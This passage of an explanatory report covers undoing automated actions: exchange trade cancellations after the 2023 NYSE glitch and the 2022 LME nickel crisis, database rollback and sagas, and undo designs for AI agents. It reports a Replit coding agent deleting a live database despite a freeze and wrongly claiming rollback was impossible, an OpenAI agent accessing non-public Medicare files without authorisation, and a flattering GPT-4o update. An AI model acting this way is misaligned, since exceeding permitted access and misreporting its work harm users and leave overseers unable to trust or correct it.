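| 1:48 a.m. | Staff notice that both systems are running. They shut down the backup and restart the main system. |
| 2:20 a.m. | The main system reconnects to NYSE's market data, which still contains the zero quotes. |
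| 9:30 a.m. | The main system treats the 2,824 securities as already opened and skips their auctions. |
| 9:48 a.m. | NYSE tells the market that all systems are operational. |
| 10:09 a.m. | Staff discover that some auctions did not take place. |
| 10:21 a.m. | NYSE tells its members about the problem. |

After a restart, the main system determined whether a security's auction had taken place by checking whether the feed had already published an NYSE quote for it that day. The feed normally published such a quote only after the auction, so the system treated the zero quotes as proof that the auction had taken place.

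Without the auctions, NYSE's computer cancelled orders that traders had entered only for the auction. It then matched the remaining orders, in some cases at prices far from those on other venues. The price bands could not prevent this, because they start from the first trade on the listing exchange and take a moment to reach the exchanges. In 84 securities, the first price was so far off that it put the bands in the wrong place, and trading soon paused.

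NYSE reviewed the trades without waiting for requests. According to its statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), it cancelled a trade if the security had missed its opening auction, the trade took place after 9:30:00 but before the bands arrived, and the price was further from the reference price than the LULD percentage. About 4,341 trades in 251 securities met all three conditions.

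For a large company with a reference price of $50, NYSE would cancel a sale at $47.40 but let one at $47.60 stand. In an event this large, the 2010 rules would probably have allowed cancellation only at $35 or lower, which is at least 30 percent below the reference price. The new rules therefore allowed many more cancellations for this kind of failure. But trades made after the price bands arrived were not cancelled, even if the bands were set at the wrong prices.

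NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities as aberrant. The mark removed their prices from the day's official high and low but did not cancel the trades.

Firms that still had losses could claim compensation under a separate rule, Rule 18, for failures of NYSE's equipment or software. A member firm had three business days to describe in writing the loss and any steps it had taken to reduce it, according to NYSE (2022). The exchange reviewed claims at the end of the month.

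Brokers and market makers submitted thousands of claims. ThinkAdvisor's *Investors Burned in NYSE Trading Chaos Demand Compensation* (2023) reported that the claims were likely to exceed the $500,000 a month that NYSE set aside for disruptions. Global Trading's *NYSE trading glitch triggers lawsuits* put the total at more than $20 million but gave no source.

In early February, NYSE planned to pay most claims in full, according to American Banker's *NYSE plans to pay in full majority of claims tied to glitch*. Bloomberg (2023) reported that about 40 percent of claims did not qualify, including those for trades on other exchanges that NYSE's wrong prices had triggered. Firms could appeal. But an NYSE spokesperson said that the exchange expected to reimburse members "100% for all impacted orders that were received by the exchange", as quoted in GOBankingRates' *NYSE Will Pay Back Investors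 Who Suffered Losses* (2023). Both can be true, because NYSE's reimbursement did not cover orders sent to other exchanges, even if its error had caused the loss.

The SEC brought its case three years later, in March 2026. It found that NYSE had no written procedure for checking whether its auctions had taken place. Staff could see whether a security was open for trading, but not how it had opened. The SEC also found that NYSE had broken its own rules by failing to hold the auctions. Neither violation concerned NYSE's choice of which trades to cancel. NYSE agreed to pay $9 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026).

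## Who pays when trades are cancelled?

When an exchange cancels a trade, one side loses a gain and the other gets out of a loss. The exchange cannot undo what either side did in the meantime, such as hedging on another venue, so a cancellation can leave a trader worse off than if she had never traded. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled nickel trades worth about $12 billion. A hedge fund sued the exchange, claiming $456 million in lost profits, but the court ruled against it.

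### A hedge with one side missing

Suppose a share normally trades at about $20. In a crash, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $12 and immediately sells an equivalent future at $19. If both trades stand, she earns $7 a share wherever the price goes next. But the exchange then cancels her share purchase, while her sale of the future on another exchange stands.

| Later price | Result if both trades stand | Result if the purchase is cancelled |
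|---|---|---|
| $17 | $7,000 gain | $2,000 gain |
| $20 | $7,000 gain | $1,000 loss |
| $25 | $7,000 gain | $6,000 loss |

At a price of $20, the cancellation moves $8,000 from the trader to the seller, who returns $12,000 and gets back shares worth $20,000. The trader wanted no exposure to the price, but now she loses money whenever it rises. She can end that exposure by buying back the future, but only once she knows about the cancellation, and a US exchange could take an hour to decide.

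In a letter quoted in the SEC's September 2010 order on cancellations, the trading firm GETCO warned that this uncertainty could spread. It argued that some firms trade less until they know what they own, while others hedge based on a guess and add to the volatility. Another firm, Newedge, wanted exchanges to announce cancellations quickly and to everyone, so that no group of traders had an advantage.

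A small risk of cancellation should not deter the trader in the example. She gains $7,000 if the trade stands and loses $1,000 if it is cancelled, so she comes out ahead on average unless the chance of cancellation is above 87.5 percent. The risk matters more to a buyer who can't hedge, especially if officials wait to see where the price goes. Suppose the price is equally likely to return to $20 or fall to $8. Someone who buys 1,000 shares at $12 then either gains $8,000 or loses $4,000, for an average gain of $2,000. If officials cancel the purchase only when the price recovers, the buyer loses the possible gain and the average result becomes a loss of $2,000. A sensible buyer would not bid under that policy, even though a bid at $12 might have stopped the fall.

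If the threshold is fixed in advance, a buyer at least knows which bids are safe. If exchanges cancel trades 30 percent or more below $20, her purchase stands at $14.50 but not at $13.50. That gives her a reason to bid above $14, which also helps the seller. The number of bids deterred by the fear of cancellation is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from trading firms, which profit when their purchases stand.

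### Errors that ruin firms

Without cancellation, a typing mistake or a faulty program can transfer large sums to whoever is on the other side of the trades. Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in August 2012, when most of its mistaken trades stood. It needed emergency money from investors within days and merged with GETCO the following year. The firms that sold to Knight at inflated prices had done nothing wrong, but most of them had not profited by noticing something others had missed about the companies whose shares they sold.

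The SEC's 2010 order also contains an argument about fairness. Exchanges had traditionally cancelled a trade only if its price was so far from the market that both sides should have known it might be an error. Someone who buys a $20 share for a cent can hardly claim to have relied on keeping it. The argument is much weaker at $12 during a crash, when even a careful buyer may not know whether the seller made a mistake or heard bad news.

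Cancelling erroneous trades also makes errors more likely, because a firm that expects to be rescued spends less on prevention. Suppose a broker has a 2 percent chance each year of an error that would cost $5 million. Its average loss is $100,000 a year, so it would save money by spending $70,000 a year on a check that prevents the error. If the broker expects exchanges to cancel the trades half the time, its average loss falls to $50,000 a year and the check costs more than it saves. The traders on the other side still have to deal with the cancelled trades.

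Nasdaq tried to discourage this. In June 2010 it settled with 20 firms over weak controls against erroneous orders and frivolous requests for cancellation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011). Each firm paid $10,000. In the example, even a guaranteed $10,000 fine every year would raise the broker's cost to only $60,000, still less than the price of the check. The SEC's November 2010 rule was stronger because it required controls against erroneous orders, whether or not they save the firm money.

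A percentage threshold also protects firms from the wildest errors and leaves them to pay for the smaller ones, as Knight had to.

### Nickel on 8 March 2022

The LME is the world's main centre for trading industrial metals. Its most traded nickel contract, for delivery in three months, cost about $27,000 to $29,000 a tonne in the days before Monday, 7 March 2022. The timeline comes from two court judgments and the *Final Notice* (2025) of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

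| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, close | $28,919 | |
| 7 March, close | $48,078 | The largest one-day rise in at least 20 years |
| 8 March, 1:00 a.m. | Below $50,000 | Electronic trading begins |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | LME staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Peak |
| 7:00 a.m. | About $80,000 | |
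| 8:15 a.m. | | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 p.m. | | The LME cancels all nickel trades since midnight |
| 16 March, 8:00 a.m. | | Nickel trading resumes |

The LME's managers could explain the rise on 7 March by Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the fear of sanctions on Russian metal, but they had no such explanation for the next morning's rise. Later investigations pointed to a short squeeze. Several firms with short positions, which lose money when the price rises, bought nickel to limit their losses and raised the price further. One was the Chinese company Tsingshan, which had built its position in private deals outside the exchange, where the LME could not see it.

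The price threatened the exchange because of margin, the security that members deposit with the clearinghouse, LME Clear, in case they cannot meet their obligations. When the price rises, members with short positions have to deposit more. If it rises from $48,078 to $80,000 a tonne, a member with a short position of 1,000 tonnes has about $32 million in extra losses to cover.

At 7:24 a.m. LME Clear's head of market risk calculated that members would have to deposit another $19.75 billion by 9:00. The clearinghouse had called for about $7 billion during all of 7 March, which was a record, and three members had missed the first deadline. The LME now expected at least five members to default and considered four more at risk.

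### Why the exchange cancelled a whole morning's trades

At 9:00 the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, met at least 24 other executives online for 52 minutes. They discussed four options. *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (Males, 2024), the leading judgment in the Court of Appeal, sets out these options and the objections to each.

| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and base margin on their prices | Several members might default at once |
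| Let the trades stand and base margin on the 7 March close | LME Clear might hold too little security |
| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | Buyers and sellers might not have agreed to those prices |
| Cancel the trades | Sellers would lose their profits |

Everyone who spoke rejected the first option. If a member with a large short position defaulted, LME Clear would have to buy nickel to close the position, which would raise the price and could cause more defaults. Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, later called this a "death spiral". The nickel market was closed, so the spiral could not have started immediately, but LME Clear would have held too little collateral until trading resumed and would then have had to start buying.

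The main dispute was over the second option, which was to let the trades stand but base margin on Monday's price. The extra deposit would have been $570 million according to Males, or $750 million according to the lower court's judgment, *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (Swift and Bright, 2023). Either sum is a small fraction of $19.75 billion. But if a member defaulted on trades made that morning, a court might calculate LME Clear's liability from prices as high as $100,000, while LME Clear would have based margin on a price of $48,078. Farnham said the clearinghouse could not accept that gap, and he believed even the smaller margin call might push some members into default.

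The executives quickly rejected price adjustment, although CME uses it for futures. It works best when there is a reliable price to adjust trades to, and on that morning nobody knew what nickel was worth.

Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the "last known good state", the close on Monday 7 March. As a result, the LME also cancelled trades made early the next morning at prices much closer to Monday's, before staff switched off the price bands.

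The buyers no longer had to pay the extreme prices, but the cancellation also undid their purchases. A firm that had bought nickel at $80,000 to close a short position was short again, and it could not trade on the LME for eight days. During that time, Tsingshan's banks arranged a support package for the company.

### Elliott and Jane Street go to court

The hedge fund group Elliott had expected nickel to rise and held options to buy it at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. Between 4:23 and 8:07 a.m. on 8 March, it agreed to sell nickel at the new prices. When these sales were cancelled, Elliott lost one side of a profitable combination, like the trader in the share example, though its options still had value at Monday's price. It put its lost net profits at $456 million. The trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million.

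Under British law, an exchange does not have to pay damages for what it does as a regulator unless it acted in bad faith or breached someone's human rights. Nobody alleged bad faith, so the two firms argued that the LME had acted unlawfully and deprived them of their possessions, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

Swift and Bright dismissed both claims in November 2023. Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, quote Jane Street's view that traders "should have confidence that trades entered in good faith are respected". Jane Street did not appeal. Elliott appealed and lost on 7 October 2024.

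The appeal judges agreed with Elliott on some points. The lower court had found that Elliott had no possessions to lose because its trades, unlike Jane Street's, had not finished going through the clearinghouse. Males thought this distinction made no practical difference, since only routine processing was left. But every LME trade was subject to a rule that let the exchange cancel it in exceptional circumstances, so Elliott's rights merely "proved to be less valuable than Elliott had hoped" when the exchange lawfully used that power.

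Elliott also objected that nobody had asked for its views. Worried members had called Chamberlain that morning, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. The judges considered an open meeting impractical, because it might have delayed the decision until the next day while the clearinghouse was short of collateral and other metals kept trading. They added that the 8:15 notice had warned of possible cancellations, leaving firms almost four hours to raise concerns. These points answer the legal complaint better than the practical one, because a firm that can call the chief executive has more influence over a discretionary decision than one that learns about it from a public notice.

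Elliott's lawyers also argued that Chamberlain should have found out why the price had risen. The court disagreed because he had seen an extreme rise with no rational explanation and had to act quickly. Knowing about the short squeeze would only have confirmed his view.

### The fine for the LME's own controls

The courts decided whether the LME could lawfully cancel the trades. The FCA investigated the events that led to the cancellation, and on 19 March 2025 it fined the LME £9,245,900, its first enforcement action against a UK investment exchange. The LME accepted the findings and received a 30 percent discount.

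The exchange had price bands, but its staff treated them mainly as protection against typing mistakes and faulty programs. If traders confirmed that they meant to pay a price outside the bands, staff let the trade through. On the night of 8 March, the team in Hong Kong widened the bands several times and then switched them off for almost three and a half hours. The price rose from $60,000 to more than $100,000 in the first 79 minutes.

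The staff on duty were junior, and nobody had trained them to recognise when genuine trades could make a market disorderly. Senior managers in London had discussed the danger of prices rising further that evening, but did not tell the Hong Kong team to call them if this happened. The team's automatic emails about the rising price went to mailboxes that nobody checked overnight. Chamberlain cancelled the trades without knowing that the bands had been off.

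The FCA did not penalise the decision to cancel, and the fine did not compensate anyone who had lost a trade. When an exchange can cancel trades without paying damages, traders bear most of the cost of its control failures, so it has less reason to be careful, like a broker that expects to be rescued. The risk to its reputation and the prospect of a fine encourage care, but the fine in this case was small compared with the sums at stake. The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange* converts Elliott's claimed loss to £360 million, and the fine was less than 3 percent of that.

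### What a cancellation leaves in place

The LME could cancel the trades cleanly only because LME Clear had not yet called for margin at the new prices. Members would have had to pay by 9:00 a.m., three hours before the cancellation. By then they might have sold other metals or shares to raise the cash. The clearinghouse could have returned the cash but not those assets, which the buyers would have been entitled to keep. The notice that suspended trading at 8:15 therefore also temporarily fixed margin at Monday's closing price.

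A sale made by a stop-loss order can stand even if the exchange cancels the trade that triggered it. Suppose a share is at $50 on a venue without price bands, and the exchange cancels trades at least 10 percent away from that price. A mistaken order sells at $40 and triggers another investor's stop-loss order, set at $48. By the time her order executes, a bid at $47 has appeared, so she sells there. The exchange cancels the sale at $40, but hers stands because $47 is only 6 percent below the reference price. If the price returns to $50, the cancelled trade has cost her $3 a share.

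Bloomberg Law pointed out that an erroneous trade can also trigger a trading pause or short-selling restrictions. An exchange can remove the price from its records, but it cannot restore the trading time people lost. It also has no power over trades on other venues, even if its own wrong price caused them.

Trades can be cancelled only until settlement is final, usually about a day after the trade for US shares, because afterwards the buyer may have sold the shares to someone else and the seller may have spent the money. Nickel contracts for delivery in three months left far more time, though other contracts were due for delivery on 9 March, and the LME postponed those deliveries. The margin deadline came much sooner than settlement. In practice, a trade can become hard to cancel cleanly long before settlement, as soon as people start acting on it.

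### Berkshire Hathaway on 3 June 2024

Cancelling trades can divide losses unevenly, as happened after a price error in New York on the morning of 3 June 2024. A fault in the price bands sent out through the consolidated feed led to trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared at $185.10.

NYSE cancelled every trade in the shares between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m. at or below $603,718.30. Anyone who had sold a share for $185.10 got it back, and the buyer lost a windfall they couldn't reasonably have expected to keep.

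Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had seen the low price and sent market orders to buy while trading was halted. When trading resumed, the price jumped, and some of their orders executed at more than $700,000 a share. NYSE refused to cancel these trades. Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers and reported a loss of about $48 million.

The customers probably hoped to pay about $185, but the exchange would have cancelled those purchases like the others, so they had no realistic chance of a bargain. They were partly responsible, because a limit order would have protected them. Still, the false price had prompted their orders, and the cancellation helped only the people who had traded at that price.

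### Fixed thresholds or discretion

A fixed threshold lets traders work out in advance whether a trade will stand. It also protects officials from pressure, because they have little to decide. But a percentage cannot account for what caused an error or who will be unable to pay.

Suppose the LME had been bound to cancel only nickel trades at least 30 percent above Monday's close, or about $62,500. Many of the trades made before staff switched off the bands would have stood, and sellers would have known which prices risked cancellation. But if margin rises in proportion to the price, members would still have owed roughly $9 billion in extra margin with nickel at $62,500. That is more than the record sum called the day before, which some members had struggled to pay. So the more predictable rule might not have prevented defaults.

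Males thought it might even be undesirable to define "exceptional" circumstances in advance. Leaving the term undefined is reasonable for a crisis nobody has foreseen, but it leaves traders uncertain and gives them a reason to lobby. Elliott, for example, could have read the LME's rule before trading and still not known which of its sales would stand.

Officials can also change their minds, as NYSE did over the U.S. Bancorp shares that traded at about a tenth of their value in June 2010. On 23 July it announced, "after extensive consultation", that the trades would stand. Four days later, according to Bloomberg Law, it announced that it would cancel them. More than five weeks had passed since the trades, and at the time trades usually settled in three days. A buyer who had spent $8,000 on 100 shares worth about $80,000 first heard that she could keep them, and then that she could not. Traders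 needed a final decision in June, though cancellation was probably the fairer result, since the price reflected a mistake in the number of shares.

The two approaches suit different problems. Errors in single stocks are common enough for exchanges to set percentages and deadlines in advance, and the certainty this gives is very useful. A threat to the clearinghouse is rare and hard to describe beforehand, so some discretion is hard to avoid. Even then, an exchange can specify who decides, how quickly, and whether it will hear from traders on both sides. It is also less likely to need such a decision if it has price limits that staff cannot switch off on their own. If the LME had kept such a limit in force that night, there would have been no trades at $80,000 or $100,000 to cancel.

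## What can and cannot be undone after an automated system has acted?

Whether people can undo an automated system's action depends largely on what others did before anyone noticed the mistake. Suppose a shop's software agent mistakenly cuts the price of a $500 bicycle to $50. If nobody has seen the new price, the shop can restore the earlier state by changing it back. If a customer has already paid $50, the shop needs a compensating action, such as a refund and an apology. If the agent has also emailed a discount code to 10,000 people, the shop can withdraw the code, but some people will have used it or turned down a competitor's offer because of it. If the email showed every customer's address to every recipient, the shop cannot undo the disclosure, because people have already seen the addresses.

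### Rolling back a database

Databases have the most reliable form of undo. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all, keeps the data correct and survives failures. Suppose a bank's computer is moving $100 from Ann's account, which holds $300, to Ben's. It first writes the old balances to a log. If it crashes after reducing Ann's balance to $200, it reads the log when it restarts and sets her balance back to $300. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray compared this to the undo command in a word processor, which also works by keeping the old values.

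Undoing a transaction gets much harder once another transaction has used the data it changed. Suppose the bank gives Ben a loan because it sees $150 in his account. If the bank then takes back the $100, it also has to undo the loan, and perhaps whatever Ben bought with it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth et al., 1990) calls this chain reaction "cascading aborts" and warns that the number of affected transactions can become uncontrollable.

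Databases generally hide a transaction's changes until it commits, at which point they become permanent. Rollback is exact largely because it happens before anyone else has relied on those changes.

### Compensating for a finished step

Hiding changes is impractical when a task takes hours or days, because everyone else has to wait for the data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, each of which becomes permanent right away. Each step has a compensating transaction. If the task fails partway through, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

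T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

Here T1 to T3 are the steps that succeeded, and C1 to C3 are their compensations.

Suppose a travel program books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, and then finds that there are no rental cars. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps a $50 fee, the customer gets back $650 of the $700. Meanwhile, another traveller may have found the flight full and taken a train, and cancelling the booking does nothing for that traveller. Garcia-Molina and Salem say only that compensations, such as these cancellations, "amend a partial execution", not that they erase it.

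Some actions cannot be rolled back, however quickly someone notices. Gray's examples in the interview were drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. A new piece of metal compensates for the hole, but it is hard to say what would compensate for the missile. Whether an action can be compensated for depends on whether the people affected end up about as well off as before.

### Why a share trade is an easy case

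A mistaken share trade is among the easiest actions between two firms to undo. The clearinghouse has one authoritative record of who owes what, the gains and losses are in money, and there is time to correct the record before settlement. Even so, cancelling a trade can leave an innocent trader with only one side of a hedge.

The theft from The DAO in June 2016 shows how much harder it is to undo a transaction without that interval. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Normally, nobody can revoke a payment on Ethereum after a few minutes. A thief used a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. No official had the power to cancel the transfer, and some users argued that it should stand because the program's own rules had allowed it.

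In July most of Ethereum's users and operators adopted new software that moved the fund's ether to an account where its investors could collect it. A minority refused and kept running the old software, which split Ethereum into two ledgers with a shared history. The theft was never reversed on the smaller one, Ethereum Classic.

This remedy was possible partly because of luck. The fund's program kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks before the thief could spend it, which acted as an accidental settlement period. The new software also didn't rewind the ledger, so a month of other people's payments stayed valid. It was a compensating action, but it required changing the rules of the whole system.

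The operators of Sui, a newer blockchain, acted faster in May 2025, when a thief took roughly $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. They refused to process payments from the thief's accounts, which froze about $160 million, and later voted to move that money without the thief's consent so that Cetus could repay its users. But the thief had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's operators had no power, just as a stock exchange cannot halt trading on another venue. The freeze also showed that payments on Sui are final only as long as its operators agree that they are, which helps victims of theft but could hurt anyone who has a dispute with the operators.

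### What can AI agents undo?

AI agents act on many different systems, so a single task can include some actions that are easy to undo and others that are impossible to undo. The table shows the best remedy usually available.

| Action | Best remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore the saved version | The loss of edits that others made later |
| Deleting data that has a backup | Restore the backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
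| Deleting data that has no backup | Often none | People may be able to rebuild part of it from other records |
| Making a payment | Compensate, through a refund or the bank | Fees, delays, and a loss if the recipient has spent the money |
| Sending a message | Withdraw it and send a correction | Whatever readers learned or did because of it |
| Publishing code | Withdraw it and publish a fixed version | Copies that others have downloaded or built into their own products |
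| Disclosing information | None for the disclosure itself | Others' knowledge, though changing a leaked password makes it useless |
| Physical acts | Repair or compensate for damage | Injuries and deaths, which have no remedy |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private document with a saved copy can meet all three conditions, but the same edit to a public web page fails the last one as soon as a visitor reads it.

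Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They rated 333 as having no effect on the outside world. Of the other 203, they rated 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable.

These ratings are drafts and may be too optimistic. Sufi, who helped create the categories, later reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. Since even someone who helped create the categories disagreed with the draft this often, a company should not let an agent act alone just because someone has labelled a tool reversible.

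### A database that came back

In July 2025, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, it deleted a live database despite a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to the project. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit later confirmed that the recovered data came from a backup, SFist (2025) reports.

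Despite what the agent claimed, the deletion turned out to be reversible because a backup existed. An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone comes from the same model that made the mistake, so someone has to check it against the backups. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the claim.

Replit responded by improving its rollback system and automatically separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones. The separation is probably more valuable because it keeps an agent from reaching the live database and deleting it, whereas a backup helps only after the damage and may not contain the latest data.

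### Files that nobody can unread

A disclosure is different because restoring the original files does not undo it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It was looking for information on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

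OpenAI can delete any copies it has, and the government can fix the weakness in the portal. These measures can limit further harm but can't undo the access. The harm here seems small because of what the files contained. If they had been medical records, the same measures would have done little for the patients.

The government also had no chance to act early. Its own systems had not detected the access, and OpenAI, which noticed it in August, did not tell the government until 10 September, about three months after it happened. OpenAI reported it by email to a public-facing mailbox for such reports. It said it had spent the time since August checking the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra as well.

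Early notice of a disclosure can reduce the harm, even though the disclosure cannot be reversed. If the files had contained passwords, for example, the government could have changed them in June instead of leaving them usable until September.

### Designs for undo in AI agents

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for undoing AI agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first and let its user keep or undo the result.

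Their software offers two ways to undo changes to files and databases. With versioning, it saves the old state, or keeps a database transaction open until the user approves the result. This guarantees that the old state can be restored exactly, but other users of the database may have to wait. With reversal, it has a language model write a second command that undoes the first. Other users can keep working, but the model may get the second command wrong, so the software can first try both commands on a small test copy.

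GoEX limits the damage from actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, by restricting what the agent can access. If a user asks it to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent gets the login details for Slack but not for the user's bank. The first version decided which details to provide by looking for the service's name in the request. This was crude, because a request that included "don't touch my bank account" could have given the agent the bank login too.

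*POLAR* (2026) describes two later designs that borrow more directly from sagas. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions while it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent uses the list to reverse them. In both designs, how well an action can be undone depends on whether a suitable reverse action exists.

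### Does undo work in tests?

In tests, the ability to undo steps has helped agents complete tasks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The software restores the agent's files and task record to that point and adds a note on what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8 percent of the time when it could rewind, compared with 62.2 percent when it could only carry on.

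The researchers then removed parts of the software to see which ones mattered. When the software restored the agent's record but not its files, the agent was working from a record that no longer matched those files, and the success rate dropped to 43.9 percent, well below the rate with no rewinding.

The same mismatch can arise outside the files. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's own context, but the outside world only partly. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to other services. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the payment. The money is still gone, but the restored record does not show it, so the agent may pay again unless the note mentions the payment. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that keeps a separate record of irreversible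 effects to prevent such repeats.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to avoid the problem by delaying an agent's outside effects. The software makes the agent's changes on a shadow copy of its files and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the task as a whole. If the check fails, it discards the copy and sends nothing. The delay is something like the interval before a share trade settles.

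An evaluation of Cordon compared its rollback with commands from Git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code. The testers created five kinds of failure, three times each, and then checked whether work could resume correctly.

| Method | Median number of differences left | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

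The simpler Git commands failed mainly because they ignore files that Git does not track. The more thorough clean-up removed those files but did not restore changed file permissions. An undo command can therefore work as designed without returning the system to its earlier state. The comparison somewhat favours Cordon because its developers chose the failures. Five kinds of failure are also too few to show how well it would work in ordinary use.

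Cordon can hold back only effects that pass through it. A tool with hidden effects, or one that Cordon does not support, can still change the outside world immediately. Delaying effects also works poorly when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. An agent negotiating a delivery date, for instance, has to send its first message before it can know what the second should say.

### Undo can erase other people's work

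Restoring an earlier state perfectly can still be the wrong result, because it can erase legitimate later work. Waghmare and Sufi made an unwanted edit to a text file, then a legitimate one, and tried to remove only the unwanted edit. Restoring the saved file erased the legitimate edit every time. A merge method preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

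The same problem occurred in a small database. If a tool had created a table and someone later added a row, undoing the tool's action by deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that compared only the starting and final states would have passed. A useful test has to check that the mistake is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

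These were simple tests on local files, with one change at a time. In a busy company, many people and agents may be changing the same data while someone tries to repair it. That person must also know which later decisions relied on the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that the vast majority of systems cannot identify those decisions. If an agent stores a false note that a supplier has closed, deleting the note a month later does not show which orders the agent placed with other suppliers because of it.

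### Who would run the undo?

Many actions can be undone only with someone else's help. An agent can restore its own files, but only a bank can reverse a bank transfer, and only a platform can take down a post. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) therefore treats rollback as shared infrastructure, with standard ways to request a reversal and carry it out. For example, it suggests that two users could agree in advance to void a trade between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards.

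Some businesses would have reason to resist. A shop that cannot predict how many orders customers will reverse does not know how much stock to buy, and reviewing the requests costs money, whether people or software do it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in if the benefits outweigh these costs, as the US has done with a law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

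Easy rollback could also make agents' developers and users less careful, like a broker that expects exchanges to cancel its mistaken trades. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for access to rollback through insurance premiums or deductibles. With a $200 deductible, a user whose agent makes a $1,000 mistake would still lose $200 and so have some reason to supervise it. But the deductible would have to be large enough to change behavior, and a company running thousands of agents might treat it as a business expense.

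### Restoring an earlier model

AI developers can also replace a faulty model with its previous version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Users then got answers from the older model, but the rollback did not change the answers they already had or reverse any decision based on them, such as quitting a job.

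Restoring an earlier version of a model works like a trading halt, not a trade cancellation. It stops new effects but does not reverse old ones, and the same is true of the pauses that AI developers announced in 2026. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may have sent money, changed records or published code before anyone replaced it. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot be sure of stopping even new effects, because other people can keep running their copies.

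A faulty version of an AI agent can also affect the version that replaces it. Suppose an updated purchasing agent wrongly records that a supplier offers a 30 percent discount. If the developer restores the old model but keeps the agent's memory, the old model will read the false record and may order too much. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole recovery procedure in advance, including the agent's settings, tools and stored memory.

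To deal with effects in outside systems, the developer needs a log of what the faulty version did. The developer can then cancel orders, request refunds and warn the people affected, one action at a time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* also recommends that, before switching on a new version, the developer identify the actions that nobody can reverse and put stricter controls on them.

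## Can halts and cancellations replace human review of each action?

Halts and cancellations can replace human review of each action if a failure quickly shows up in something a computer can measure, stopping is safe, and the remaining harm is small or reversible. Share markets nearly meet these conditions, though people still choose the thresholds, restart trading and rule on disputed trades. When harm is permanent and hard to detect, the damage done while waiting for a halt can far outweigh the effort of reviewing each action.

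### Why people cannot review every order

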